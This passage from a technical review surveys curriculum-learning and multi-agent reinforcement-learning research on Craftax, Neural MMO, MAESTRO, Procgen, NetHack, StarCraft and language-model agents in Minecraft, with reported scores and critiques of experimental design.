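*Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, November 2025) cited a best average score of 18% of the maximum. This is about 41 points, roughly the value of all 25 basic achievements and five intermediate ones. According to *CODE-SHARP* (2026), agents trained on Craftax had reached only the first four floors by early 2026.

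Trained neural networks have improved slowly since then. In *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents for two billion steps, using hand-written rules to choose what to practise. Many practice episodes start from a point the agent has already reached, such as having certain tools on a certain floor. They compared the result with plain PPO, using the same network, and with the published score for *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, in which a language model writes the practice levels.

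An ordinary computer program has by far the best Craftax score in late 2026. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, Gallego (2026) had AI coding agents write the program and repeatedly improve it.

| Player | Average return | Share of the 226 maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO with a Transformer memory | 41.9 | 18.5% |
| The same network with Zhu and colleagues' curriculum | 46.7 | 20.7% |
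| Agent with a curriculum written by a large language model | 48.6 | 21.5% |
| Gallego's program | 167.0 | 73.9% |

Gallego's program reached the last floor in 50.49% of 2,048 new worlds. A version that the coding agents refined further for the final fight beat the Necromancer in 28.37%. The comparison with the neural networks is uneven because the coding agents could read the game's source code and restart from saved positions. During play, however, the program receives only the information available to any player and makes no calls to a language model. This shows that the information on screen is enough to get through most of Craftax, so the neural networks' low scores come from how they learn.

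Zhu and colleagues' plain PPO agents entered the Gnomish Mines, the third floor, in about 5% of episodes and never beat a gnome warrior in 30,720 episodes. With the curriculum, agents entered the mines in 26% of episodes and beat a warrior in 20%. None of the agents earned any of the nine achievements worth 8 points.

Results also vary a lot by chance from run to run. After a billion steps, two of the three agents trained with the curriculum beat a warrior in about 1% of the episodes in which they entered the Mines, while the third did so in 69%. By two billion steps, all three did so in 75% to 79% of such episodes. Three more runs with the same settings ended with warrior victories in 0%, 2% and 25% of all episodes. If an agent learns to fight in a single run, that may therefore be due to luck rather than the curriculum.

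The method in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) scored 7.09% of the maximum on a separate test that limits training to a million steps.

### Why finishing a stage can be the wrong goal

Gallego also taught the coding agents in stages. At first they saw only the results of whole episodes. The average return rose from 56 to 84 in four rounds and then stopped improving, and only 0.29% of runs reached the last floor. Next, the agents worked on improving the chance of getting from each floor to the one below, which raised the share of runs reaching the last floor to about 10%. Most of the remaining improvement came after Gallego had them restart from saved positions and judge a change by whether the run eventually reached the last floor.

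The chance of reaching the last floor is the product of the chances of getting through each floor on the way. With a 92% chance on each of eight descents, the overall chance is about 50%. Improving one floor on its own can lower the overall chance, because the player's condition at the end of that floor affects the next. Gallego gives the example of a routine that succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the player so weak that it has only a 20% chance of finishing, for an overall chance of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A routine that succeeds 80% of the time and leaves the player with a 50% chance of finishing has an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

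Among 15 changes to the program, those that most raised the chance of reaching the next floor tended to raise the chance of reaching the last floor less, with a rank correlation of −0.71. One change made the program slightly less likely to reach floor 3 but raised its chance of reaching floor 8 by more than four percentage points.

The same problem could affect curricula for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues' method ends a practice episode with a bonus as soon as the agent reaches its target, so the agent has no reason to arrive in good health. They reserve roughly a fifth of practice for the ordinary game, which should help, but they didn't test how much this matters.

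The early stages were still necessary. When Gallego gave a coding agent the most advanced feedback from the start, without a working program to improve, none of its runs reached the last floor, so it had no successes to learn from. These results come from one development history, in which Gallego decided when to change the feedback, so we can't say exactly how much each kind contributed.

### Self-interested learners and experts

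*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) puts several players into Craftax-Classic, the easier version of the game, with 22 achievements and no dungeon. Each agent earns its own reward of 1 per achievement, plus a small reward for staying healthy. The agents have no common goal, but they share trees, ore and any crafting tables they build. Ye and colleagues trained four agents at a time for 100 million steps, each with its own PPO learner.

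They wanted to know whether a beginner would learn faster by watching experts. They trained the experts first, then placed them in the world with a new agent. For comparison, they made the experts invisible to the learner but left them in the world, so that learners in both groups could use the experts' tables. In a third version, the experts disappeared from view after 50 steps of each episode, to test whether the learner kept what it had picked up. The measure combines the results:

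transmission = ½ × (full − solo) / expert + ½ × (half − solo) / expert

The learners averaged 14.44 achievements when they saw the experts throughout ("full"), 14.68 when they saw them for 50 steps ("half") and 15.44 when they never saw them ("solo"). The experts themselves averaged 15.84 ("expert"), so the score is about −0.056, with an uncertainty of 0.083. Training the agent to also predict what other players would do brought the score to −0.010. Ye and colleagues conclude that the learners gained nothing measurable from the experts.

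However, the experts were barely better than the learners. A learner that never saw an expert averaged 15.44, so fully matching the experts would have given a score of only 0.025, much less than the uncertainty. The experiment could hardly have detected a benefit from watching them. A fairer test would use the full game, or experts with far more training than the learner could get.

The agents benefited from one another's work. Four agents learning together had about the same total score as one agent alone, but they were more likely to reach harder achievements, such as collecting coal and placing a furnace. When an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it more than 90% of the time. If agents had picked at random among the four players' tables, the figure would have been 75%. Agents can cooperate in this way without intending to help, because each gets the reward for placing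 a table only once per episode and so does better to use another agent's table than to use wood to build another.

Ye and colleagues also tried changing the rewards. When all the agents shared their rewards, they completed fewer achievements, probably because it was harder for each agent to learn which of its own actions had led to reward. Achievements also fell when agents could attack each other, gaining 1 for an attack and losing 0.5 for being hit. Ye and colleagues contrast this with the Neural MMO team's suggestion that competition leads to more complex behaviour. But an attack gave the same reward as an achievement, and each achievement is rewarded only once, so agents may have gained more reward by fighting. The result is therefore weak evidence about competition over food and territory, where fighting is useful only if it helps an agent survive.

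Agents also tended to drift apart, which left them little chance to learn by watching each other. A bonus for staying close kept them together but lowered their scores, because a group that moves together explores less and competes for the same materials.

### Craftax-MA: the full game with more players

Al Omari and colleagues adapted the full game for several players as Craftax-MA, which keeps the nine floors and the original rules and can give agents individual or shared rewards. They trained groups of up to four agents for a billion steps with MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO that RPM also used in Melting Pot. During training, MAPPO's value estimate can use information from all the agents, but each agent acts only on its own observations.

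Agents earned less than 15% of the maximum reward on average at every group size. The average fell as groups grew, and it fell more with shared rewards than with individual ones. Al Omari and colleagues suggest that shared rewards blur who earned each point, as in Ye and colleagues' experiment, and that this gets worse with more teammates. They also suggest that agents in larger groups compete for the same resources. Competition fits the finding that larger groups collected less food, water and stone per agent even with individual rewards, although the researchers increased the number of animals and enemies along with the number of players.

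Each group played only in its own world, where more players also made the game harder, so these scores don't show that agents in larger groups learned less. Testing agents from every group in the same conditions, as the Neural MMO tournaments did, would separate the effect of group size on learning from its effect on difficulty.

### Craftax-Coop: the Miner, the Forager and the Warrior

A single skilled player can complete Craftax, so Craftax-MA doesn't require cooperation. Al Omari and colleagues therefore made a second version, Craftax-Coop, for a team of three with fixed roles.

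| Role | What only this role can do | What it needs from teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Miner | craft pickaxes, place stones, craft and place torches | food, water and protection |
| Forager | hunt, collect water, grow and harvest crops | protection, light and shelter |
| Warrior | craft stone swords and better, use bows and make arrows | food, water, stone and ore |

The Warrior does twice the basic damage of the other two roles, and the Forager can carry more food and water. All three can move, enchant items and improve their own strength, dexterity and intelligence.

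An agent that needs something broadcasts a request, which its teammates can see for ten steps. A teammate that has the item can then give it from any distance, but agents can give only food, water and raw materials, not finished tools. Unlike a trader in Neural MMO's markets or Melting Pot's Fruit Market, the giver receives nothing in return. It has a reason to give because the whole team shares every reward.

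A stone sword is the simplest product that takes two roles:

1. The Miner collects wood, makes a wooden pickaxe at a crafting table and mines some stone.
2. The Warrior broadcasts a request for stone.
3. The Miner gives stone to the Warrior before the ten steps run out.
4. The Warrior makes the sword at a crafting table, and the whole team gets the reward.

A diamond sword takes much longer. After the stone pickaxe, the Miner has to find iron and coal, build a furnace and make an iron pickaxe before it can mine diamonds. If the surface has none, the team must go underground, where the Miner has to light the way and the Warrior has to hold off enemies. The Forager has to keep the other two fed throughout. The Warrior can ask for a diamond only after all this, so the team gets no sword if any of the three doesn't do its part.

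A player next to a dead teammate can revive it with one point of health and its inventory intact, and the episode ends only when all three players are dead. Attacks also damage teammates, so players can hurt each other by accident. Because roles put some achievements out of reach for some players, the team's maximum is 581 points rather than 3 × 226 = 678.

### What the teams learned

Al Omari and colleagues trained independent PPO, PQN and MAPPO on Craftax-Coop for a billion steps, with three runs each. In independent PPO, each agent learns by itself, without using its teammates' information. PQN learns to predict each action's value and adds up the three agents' predictions to estimate the team's value. MAPPO learned fastest at first but finished with the lowest score, although the differences were small.

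MAPPO's teams nevertheless traded the most, followed by independent PPO and then PQN. MAPPO's Warriors also made stone swords most often, while PQN's never did, so at least some of the trades were useful. Better cooperation may have failed to raise the score because a stone sword is worth only 1 of 581 points. The agents could earn more by each doing simple things well. MAPPO also trained in fewer parallel worlds because it needed more memory, which may have held it back. As in the Melting Pot contest, a team's score is a poor measure of how well it cooperates.

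Most of the trained agents died of hunger or thirst. An agent that doesn't ask for water suffers only many steps later, when the cause is hard to identify. Al Omari and colleagues therefore added a reward of 0.1 for each unit of food or water an agent gained and a penalty of 0.1 for each unit it lost. An agent can't exploit this by eating repeatedly, because it has to lose each unit before it can regain it. Scores rose noticeably, which suggests that the delay was a large part of the problem.

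Al Omari and colleagues continued training MAPPO to five billion steps, but the last four billion added only 2% of the maximum reward. Even then, agents reached the Gnomish Mines in fewer than 2% of episodes. In 2024, Matthews and colleagues had similarly found that training a single agent for ten billion steps was barely better than training it for one billion.

### Fixed challenges and living rivals

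Al Omari and colleagues name Neural MMO as the work most like theirs. They say its complexity comes mostly from interactions between agents, while Craftax's own mechanics provide a "static and challenging complexity". A gnome warrior in Craftax has 9 health whether it faces a beginner or an expert, whereas a Neural MMO agent's neighbours improve along with it.

Fixed content makes scores easier to compare. An agent that averages 47 points in 2026 has done better than one that averaged 41 in 2024, whereas a Neural MMO agent's completion rate depends on who else is on the map. The designers can also set the order of the skills by choosing which tools each material needs and how much reward each floor gives. But the game can't get harder once an agent has mastered it, and there is nothing new to learn after the Necromancer because new maps don't add enemies or recipes.

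Fixed content also doesn't guarantee a usable curriculum. To get from the dungeon to the Gnomish Mines, an agent must kill eight enemies, then use torches, then fight stronger enemies, and most trained agents stop there. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, each new strategy only had to beat the current opponents, who were about as good as the learner.

The two designs also differ in how agents specialise. Neural MMO's developers hoped that agents would choose professions to fill gaps that other players left in the market. In Craftax-Coop, the designers assign the professions and make them necessary, so the experiments test whether agents can learn to cooperate in the roles they are given. For example, a Miner can learn to give stone to a Warrior. Nobody has tested whether agents would choose these roles themselves.

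## Do curriculum methods carry over from one platform to another?

Researchers usually test a new curriculum method on the game they designed it for. Moving it to another game takes a lot of work, because most published code mixes the curriculum with the training program. Sullivan and colleagues wrote the Syllabus library to separate them. They used it to run the same methods on Procgen, Neural MMO 2.0, Crafter (the game that Craftax-Classic copies) and NetHack (the dungeon game that inspired Craftax's floors). Nobody had tried automatic curricula on Neural MMO or NetHack before.

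To make the comparison fair, they tuned each method separately for every game. Their versions of the methods matched the original programs' learning curves on the original games. They also tested all agents on tasks drawn evenly, because a curriculum that favours easy levels raises the training score without making the agent any better. If a method failed in this study, coding errors or poor tuning are therefore unlikely to be the cause.

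### Scoring tasks by success rate

Level replay ranks levels by the error in the agent's value predictions, while the other methods in the study rank tasks by the agent's success rate.

*Learning progress* dates from 2021, when researchers used it with an exploration bonus to train Minecraft agents that regularly found diamonds. The program keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate on each task, one of which responds faster to recent attempts than the other.

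learning progress = | fast average − slow average |

Suppose an agent has recently made a stone pickaxe in 30% of its attempts, while the slow average of its success rate is still 10%. The task's score is the gap between the two rates, 0.2. The score is also 0.2 if the recent rate has dropped to 10% while the slow average is still 30%, so the agent gets more practice at skills it is forgetting. A task scores zero if the agent always fails it or always completes it.

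*OMNI* adds a language model to a curriculum based on learning progress. An agent that can collect five pieces of coal may still be improving at collecting six, but practicing that teaches it little. OMNI gives the language model the agent's success rates. The model starts with the tasks the agent does best and labels the others that are no longer interesting, and OMNI stops choosing those.

*Sampling for learnability* needs only the current success rate p:

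learnability = p × (1 − p)

| Success rate | Calculation | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.05 | 0.0475 |

A task the agent nearly always fails gets the same score as one it nearly always completes. If these three tasks were the only ones and the program sampled them in proportion to their scores, the agent would spend about 72% of its practice on the middle task and 14% on each of the others. The published method instead samples evenly from a short list of the highest-scoring tasks, with some draws from the full set. Sullivan and colleagues found that sampling in proportion to the score worked about as well and had two fewer settings to tune.

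Selecting tasks by learnability can waste practice on tasks that depend on luck. If a coin toss decides the outcome, the success rate p stays at 0.5 and the task keeps the highest possible learnability score, while its learning progress falls to zero.

Both measures also need a definition of success. Crafter has one, because the agent either completes a task such as "collect 5 coal" or doesn't. In the other games, Sullivan and colleagues rescaled the agent's return to between 0 and 1 and used that as the success rate. They tried OMNI only on Crafter, because OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, and a level's seed number doesn't describe what is in the level.

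### Results on the four games

| Game | What the program chose | Result compared with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen | one of 200 level seeds | Level replay did better. Sampling for learnability matched it, and learning progress did not help. |
| Crafter | one of 1,129 tasks | Success-based methods did much better. Level replay improved slowly. |
| NetHack | a level seed | Level replay did about the same. Success-based methods learned faster at first and finished lower. |
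| Neural MMO | a map | No method did better. |

Sullivan and colleagues trained agents on ten of Procgen's 16 games for 25 million steps. The success-based methods did not beat level replay in any of them. Surprisingly, random sampling was the only method whose agents scored at all in Dodgeball.

They found that replay's advantage on Procgen also depends on the learner. When they replaced PPO with Phasic Policy Gradient, the algorithm behind the winning entry in the 2020 Procgen competition, replay did worse than random sampling. Training the value estimate for three passes over each batch instead of one made replay match random sampling but not beat it. In another test, as they delayed the scores that replay uses, its advantage shrank almost to nothing. Replay therefore needs value estimates that are both accurate and recent. Its advantage can fail to carry over to a different learning algorithm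 even on the same game.

The benefit of a curriculum was easiest to see in Crafter, partly because of how the researchers set up the test. The task list had 15 basic tasks, 90 variations on them (such as collecting more of the same material) and 1,024 impossible tasks that served as distractions. An agent that trained on random tasks spent more than 90% of its practice on the impossible ones and did barely better than an agent acting at random. A curriculum that drops tasks with a zero success rate avoids most of this waste immediately. The size of the gain therefore depends on both the quality of the curriculum and the poor performance of random task selection.

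Sullivan and colleagues give a second reason. In Crafter, learning one task usually makes the next one learnable, because the agent then has the tools for it. A method that follows success rates therefore moves from the wooden pickaxe to stone and then to the stone pickaxe. Among the success-based methods, sampling for learnability clearly beat learning progress. Adding OMNI's language model to it brought no improvement.

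In NetHack, a seed fixes the starting conditions, but two games from the same seed can differ greatly after a few steps. A high value error on a seed may therefore be useless for predicting the agent's next game on it. The success-based methods sped up early learning, perhaps because they found seeds with an easy start, but easy starts don't prepare an agent for a game that can take people more than 50,000 steps to win.

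### One map, 128 different games

The Neural MMO result is the most relevant to multi-agent worlds. Sullivan and colleagues trained agents with the baseline network from the 2023 competition, changing only how the program chose the maps. They suggest the curriculum methods failed because the map may have little influence on difficulty when many agents share a world. For example, an area that is easy to survive in becomes dangerous if a group of skilled fighters arrives, which the map's seed doesn't determine.

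The methods were also a poor fit because they were designed for a single agent. Sullivan and colleagues applied them to Neural MMO by treating the 128 agents' experiences as if they came from 128 separate single-player games. But the agents' results are not independent, since one agent can live longer by killing another, and all of them change as the shared policy improves. A map's score may therefore rise because of the terrain, the neighbouring agents or a change in the policy since the last visit.

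Success was also hard to measure. Sullivan and colleagues took the mean return of the most successful agent on the map and divided it by 10. If that agent averages 9.5, the map has a success rate of 0.95 and a learnability of only 0.0475, so the program would treat the map as nearly mastered even if the other 127 agents starved. The researchers say that they don't know the best way to measure success on a Neural MMO map and that they tried no other measure.

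This experiment is good evidence that existing methods don't work on Neural MMO maps without changes. It is weaker evidence that no curriculum over maps could work, since a better score might reveal useful differences between them. Still, the 2021 finding that 32 maps were enough to close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar terrain suggests that there may be few such differences.

### A handmade order of goals

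Sullivan and colleagues got a better result on Neural MMO by changing the goals. They wrote a five-stage curriculum of tasks such as surviving for a number of ticks, eating, travelling, levelling up, equipping items, buying items and killing other players. Within each stage, the program picked tasks at random. Agents moved to the next stage once their average return over 1,000 episodes reached 0.75, where completing a task was worth 1.

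Agents earned part of the reward as they made progress on a task. If the task was to survive for 100 ticks, an agent had earned a total of 0.5 after 50 ticks and 1 after 100, and it earned nothing more after that. This cap removes the incentive to keep doing something easy for the rest of the game.

All the agents reached the final stage. They did better on several measures than agents with the default survival reward. They gathered and equipped more weapons and ammunition, and died in fights more often. A third group, which practised the same kinds of tasks in random order, used weapons and items about as much as the others but did not learn some parts of the game, such as earning gold and killing computer-controlled characters.

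The comparison with random order is the useful one because it separates the effect of the order from the effect of having varied goals. It suggests that varied goals were enough for agents to learn about equipment, while the order helped them reach the harder systems. However, each group played among copies of itself, so the counts depend on the opponents. Sullivan and colleagues point out that deaths from starvation may fall because agents get better at finding food or because other agents kill them first. A tournament between the groups would have shown which was stronger.

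### Choosing opponents

None of these methods chooses the co-players. In ordinary self-play, the agent trains only with its current self. In *fictitious self-play*, it faces all its past versions with equal probability, so it continues to meet old strategies but wastes much of its practice on weak early versions.

*Prioritised fictitious self-play*, which DeepMind used for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II player, picks past versions of the agent as opponents according to how often the agent beats them. One common rule gives an opponent a weight of (1 − w)^k, where w is the agent's win rate against it and k controls how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. Suppose k is 2 and the agent beats three old versions 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, so the agent plays the easiest opponent in under 2% of its games, the middle one in 24% and the hardest in 74%.

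Sullivan and colleagues compared the three kinds of self-play in LaserTag, a small two-player game, and found no difference after about 65 million steps. But they evaluated the agents only against an opponent that acts at random, which can't exploit what an agent has forgotten, so the test was unlikely to show any benefit from playing against old versions.

A past opponent that waits in ambush may be dangerous in winding corridors but harmless in an open arena. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *MAESTRO* that a teacher should choose the level and the opponent together. They illustrate this with a small game with four levels and three possible opponents. Each number below is the student's regret, meaning how far the student falls short of the best possible result.

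| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that chooses the level and the opponent separately picks the level and the opponent with the highest average regret. Here those are level 3 and opponent C, and the student's regret on that pair is 0.4. A teacher that compares all 12 pairs picks opponent A on level 1, where the regret is 0.6. The first teacher misses this pair because opponent A is easy on level 2 and level 1 is easy against opponent B, which lowers both averages.

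### MAESTRO's method and results

MAESTRO keeps a collection of frozen copies of the student from earlier in training. Each copy has its own list of saved levels, which holds the levels where the student's estimated regret against that copy is highest. The program repeats these steps:

1. It picks an opponent, strongly favouring whichever copy has the single highest-regret level on its list. Every copy keeps a small minimum chance.
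2. It either replays a level from that copy's list or generates a new one.
3. On a replayed level, the student learns from the game. On a new level, the program only estimates the student's regret and saves the level if the estimate is high enough.
4. From time to time, it freezes the current student and adds it to the collection.

Freezing the copies keeps the scores meaningful, because if an opponent kept learning, regrets recorded against it earlier would no longer apply to its current version. The scores still go out of date as the student learns, but the program can correct for that with the staleness rule from level replay.

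Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in two games. In LaserTag, two players hunt each other through a maze, and the first to tag the other wins. Each player sees only the 5 × 5 squares in front of them. In MultiCarRacing, two cars race round a generated track and can block or push each other. On a track of 200 tiles, for example, the first car to reach each tile gets 5 points and the second gets 2.5. The agents trained for about a billion steps in LaserTag and 40 million in racing.

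The MAESTRO paper compared its method with all six combinations of two ways of choosing levels (random sampling and replay) and the three kinds of self-play. The trained agents then played each other on 13 human-designed LaserTag mazes and 21 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, none of which had appeared in training. MAESTRO's agents had the best overall results in both games. In LaserTag, agents trained with plain self-play led early on because they updated their policies more often, but MAESTRO's soon overtook them.

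MAESTRO's agents also beat specialists that had trained for the same number of updates on only the maze or track used for the match. The specialists knew the layout but had met less varied play. If memorising a course were a great advantage, we would expect the specialists to win. The result supports the idea that agents learn something transferable from varied opponents and levels.

MAESTRO's choice of levels changed during training, apparently because of the opponents. At first, it chose larger and larger LaserTag mazes with more walls. Once skilled opponents had joined the collection, it began to favour smaller mazes with many walls, where the players meet sooner. Replay that didn't choose levels and opponents jointly also favoured dense mazes but didn't shrink them as much. In a test of the trained student on 16 random levels against every saved opponent, choosing the level and the opponent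 separately by average regret again missed the pair with the highest regret.

In his thesis, Samvelyan explains that MAESTRO aims for high regret rather than, say, fast learning progress because he prefers an agent that does reasonably well everywhere to one that excels in some situations and fails badly in others. He and his colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, the student's policy minimizes its worst-case regret, but they don't establish the conditions under which training reaches one.

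MAESTRO is limited to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest extending it to larger groups and to cooperation, but that isn't simple. Ten saved copies give ten choices for a single opponent, but about 33 trillion combinations for the 127 neighbours of an agent in Neural MMO. MAESTRO can't keep a list of levels for each combination. Regret is also harder to interpret in a cooperative game, where a poor result may be the partner's fault.

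### Matching tasks to levels

Tasks and levels can be mismatched in the same way. For example, an agent can't open a red door in a level that has none. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, tested this in MiniGrid, the set of grid puzzles that Jiang and colleagues used to study level replay. Their program ATLAS separately generates a level with up to six rooms and a task of up to five steps, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Most of the resulting pairs are impossible.

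Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing, while agents trained on pairs with high estimated regret did far better on both new random pairs and 150 hand-designed puzzles. Impossible pairs have no regret, so the teacher soon stops choosing them. One version started from single rooms with one object and a one-step task, and made all its harder puzzles by editing earlier ones. It did about as well as versions that began with varied puzzles.

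This result agrees with those from Crafter and from XLand's task filter, which also helped greatly where most random tasks were useless. The experiment was single-player, though, so it did not test tasks that require another player's help.

### Levels written by a language model

Craftax shows what can be gained by changing more than the seed. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* reports an experiment in which a language model with 235 billion parameters wrote practice levels as computer programs. A program can set the terrain, put items in the agent's inventory, make enemies weaker or change the condition for opening a ladder, and it also sets a goal. The process has four steps:

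1. Choose an earlier level on which the agent succeeds at least half the time and whose existing follow-ups are all too hard. Levels with higher learnability are more likely to be chosen.
2. Give the language model a description of that level and the agent's success rates, and have it describe a new one.
3. Have it write the code for the new level.
4. Run the code briefly and discard the level if it crashes.

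One early level put workstations and plenty of materials near the agent so it could practise making iron armour. A later version removed this help and expanded the goal. The agent spent 20% of its training in the ordinary game, and its average success rate on the practice levels stayed near 50%.

The researchers compared this method with plain PPO and with random sampling, level replay and sampling for learnability over Craftax seeds. All the methods used the same network with a Transformer memory and trained for two billion steps, with eight runs each. The method with written levels averaged 48.55 points on 1,024 unseen worlds. Plain PPO, which played a fresh seed every episode, came second with 41.59. So none of the curricula over seeds beat training without one, as Sullivan and colleagues had also found on NetHack.

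The gain came from agents reaching later parts of the game. They made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best of the other methods, and entered the Gnomish Mines in 32%, compared with 9%. They also beat a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, which agents trained by the other methods never did.

| Version of the method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 48.55 |
| Earlier level chosen at random | 46.44 |
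| Language model with 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| Language model gets no information about the agent or earlier levels | 41.12 |
| Plain PPO | 41.59 |

Choosing goals without changing the world added only about one point to plain PPO's score. Most of the gain depended on changing the starting conditions or rules, for example by giving the agent a sword before it had learned to make one. Information about the agent mattered just as much, since levels written without it did not help. Choosing the earlier level at random barely lowered the averages, but it cut the rate of victories over gnome warriors from 14.7% to 0.6%.

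The comparison gives every method the same number of game steps but doesn't count the compute used to run a large language model. The method ends a practice level, with a large bonus, once the agent reaches the goal. It may therefore have the weakness that Gallego found in Craftax, where a player can reach the next stage in too poor a state to continue. Because the method relies on learnability, it can also spend practice indefinitely on a level that depends on luck.

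### A video model as a coach

A success rate of zero can mean that a task is impossible or that a single mistake keeps the agent from winning, and learnability is zero in both cases. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, tried to tell these cases apart by giving a video language model a recording of one episode, the win rate and a list of the tasks so far, and asking it for the next task.

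They tested it on StarCraft battles in which a team of learning agents fights troops controlled by the game. A task consists of the two armies and a difficulty level. In one example, the agents gained a numerical advantage but then lost to the last enemy. They had never won that task, but the video model kept assigning it, and their win rate rose to about 80%.

The agents trained for 10 million steps on each of 16 tasks. Pantè and colleagues then trained them for another 10 million steps on each of three battles that no curriculum had included. The figures are final win rates, averaged over five runs.

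| How the agents had practised | 10 Marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier practice | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Random tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Level replay, better of two versions | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Language model without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Language model with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |

The video made a large difference in the two battles with Stalkers and Zealots but none in the battle with Marines, where random tasks did about as well. With five runs and three battles, the results are uncertain by about 20 percentage points. The comparison with agents that had no earlier practice also favors the agents that did, because they had 160 million extra steps. Agents with settings tuned separately for each battle beat the video method in two of the three, although the tuning took about 100 times as much play.

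Level replay did worse than random tasks in two of the battles, and neither won in the third. On Procgen, replay makes a new choice at the start of every short episode, so one bad choice does little harm. Here it made only 16 choices, each lasting 10 million steps, so a few poor ones can spoil the whole curriculum. Replay also chose tasks with little variety. The experiment is therefore better evidence about replay in this setting than about scores in general.

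Because one video shows the whole team, the method takes no more compute to run for ten agents than for one, which is an advantage over MAESTRO. But the opponents follow fixed rules and all the agents are on the same side. A video of 128 Neural MMO agents with different goals would be much harder to interpret, and nobody has tried it.

### When the learner is the bottleneck

In all these comparisons, a curriculum may fail even though it chose good tasks, because the learner could no longer learn from them. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Kinetix, a platform that generates physics tasks from shapes, joints and thrusters. They trained PPO agents with level replay for two billion steps on small, medium and large tasks.

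As the tasks got larger, the agents solved fewer of them and the weights in their networks grew more. The value estimates also became worse predictors of which situations would turn out well, and on the largest tasks they worsened during training. This harms the agent in two ways, because PPO uses the value estimates to judge actions and level replay uses them to choose levels. On the largest tasks, replay kept prioritizing levels with low learnability, where the agent was almost certain to fail.

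Obando-Ceron and colleagues kept the curriculum the same and changed the value network in two ways. *Weight clipping* keeps every weight within a fixed limit after each update. *HL-Gauss* has the network predict probabilities for a set of value ranges instead of a single number, which limits the effect of one very wrong prediction. Together, they improved both the scores and the share of tasks solved. On the largest tasks, weight clipping accounted for most of the gain.

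The changes helped agents trained with level replay, with sampling for learnability and with ACCEL, which edits promising levels. They also helped agents trained on random levels, so part of the problem lay in PPO itself rather than in any curriculum. When training with level replay continued to five billion steps on small tasks, the ordinary agent's return fell after the first two billion, while the stabilised agent kept improving.

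These results come from a single platform with one learning agent, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues say they haven't shown that growing weights cause the failures. The results still make negative findings elsewhere harder to interpret. If the agents in NetHack or Neural MMO had stopped learning for similar reasons, a better curriculum over seeds would have made no difference. Rerunning Sullivan and colleagues' experiments with a stabilised learner would be an easy way to test this.

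### Map, task, reward or opponent?

The evidence that curriculum methods carry over is strongest for those that choose the task, if the task includes the conditions in which the agent attempts it. Curricula over tasks worked in Crafter, MiniGrid and XLand, with three different learners. They helped most where random tasks were mostly impossible, so a researcher with a well-designed set of tasks should expect smaller gains. In the experiment with written Craftax levels, naming a goal accounted for only a small part of the benefit. Telling an agent to fight in the Gnomish Mines doesn't teach it to do so if it can't get there. It has to start there or start with better equipment.

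Choosing maps by seed is the weakest curriculum method for long games. It works when the map determines most of what happens, as in Procgen's short levels, and it also helped with race tracks. But changing the seed doesn't change the rules, which cause much of the difficulty in NetHack and Craftax, or the nearby agents, which add to the difficulty in Neural MMO.

Rewards are harder to judge separately, because Neural MMO's staged rewards were in effect a sequence of tasks. The one handmade curriculum looks promising, but it comes from a supplementary experiment with no tournament. It suggests that rewarding agents for partial progress, and stopping the reward once they have made enough progress, can get them past the foraging that survival rewards encourage.

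For competitive games, opponents are probably as important as tasks. MAESTRO has the best-controlled evidence. Its agents beat those trained with every combination of separate methods for choosing tasks and opponents, though only in two-player games. RPM, which brought back old partners in Melting Pot, handles larger groups by drawing a skill level for each player and ignoring the map. A compromise for Neural MMO would be to sort saved policies into a few skill groups and choose how many neighbours come from each. Sullivan and colleagues also suggest a curriculum over opponents' strategies there. That would most directly test whether a program can improve on the autocurriculum that agents already create for one another.

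## AgentWorld: an online role-playing game for language-model agents

An agent in a Neural MMO contest usually starts with random weights and has to learn that food keeps it alive. Language models have already been trained on text about mining, cooking and sword-making, and researchers now put them into the same kind of world, usually without further training there. An agent that knows iron comes from ore can skip the early lessons, as AgentGarten's hide-and-seek players did. Researchers still need to test whether several such agents can divide a long job between them and finish it.

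### Project Sid: many agents, few tasks

*Project Sid* (2024), a technical report from the agent developer Altera, describes simulations of 10 to more than 1,000 language-model agents in Minecraft. A common problem in such groups is that agents say one thing and do another. If Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe, Abby may agree in chat while a separate module sends her exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a tool he doesn't have. Altera's design runs about ten modules at once, including memory, planning and speech. A central controller makes each high-level decision and passes it to the other modules, so that speech matches action.

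Altera reports that its agents took up specialised roles, followed and changed shared rules, and spread a religion. These claims are hard to interpret because the models' training data described all these behaviours, so the agents may have been reproducing familiar stories.

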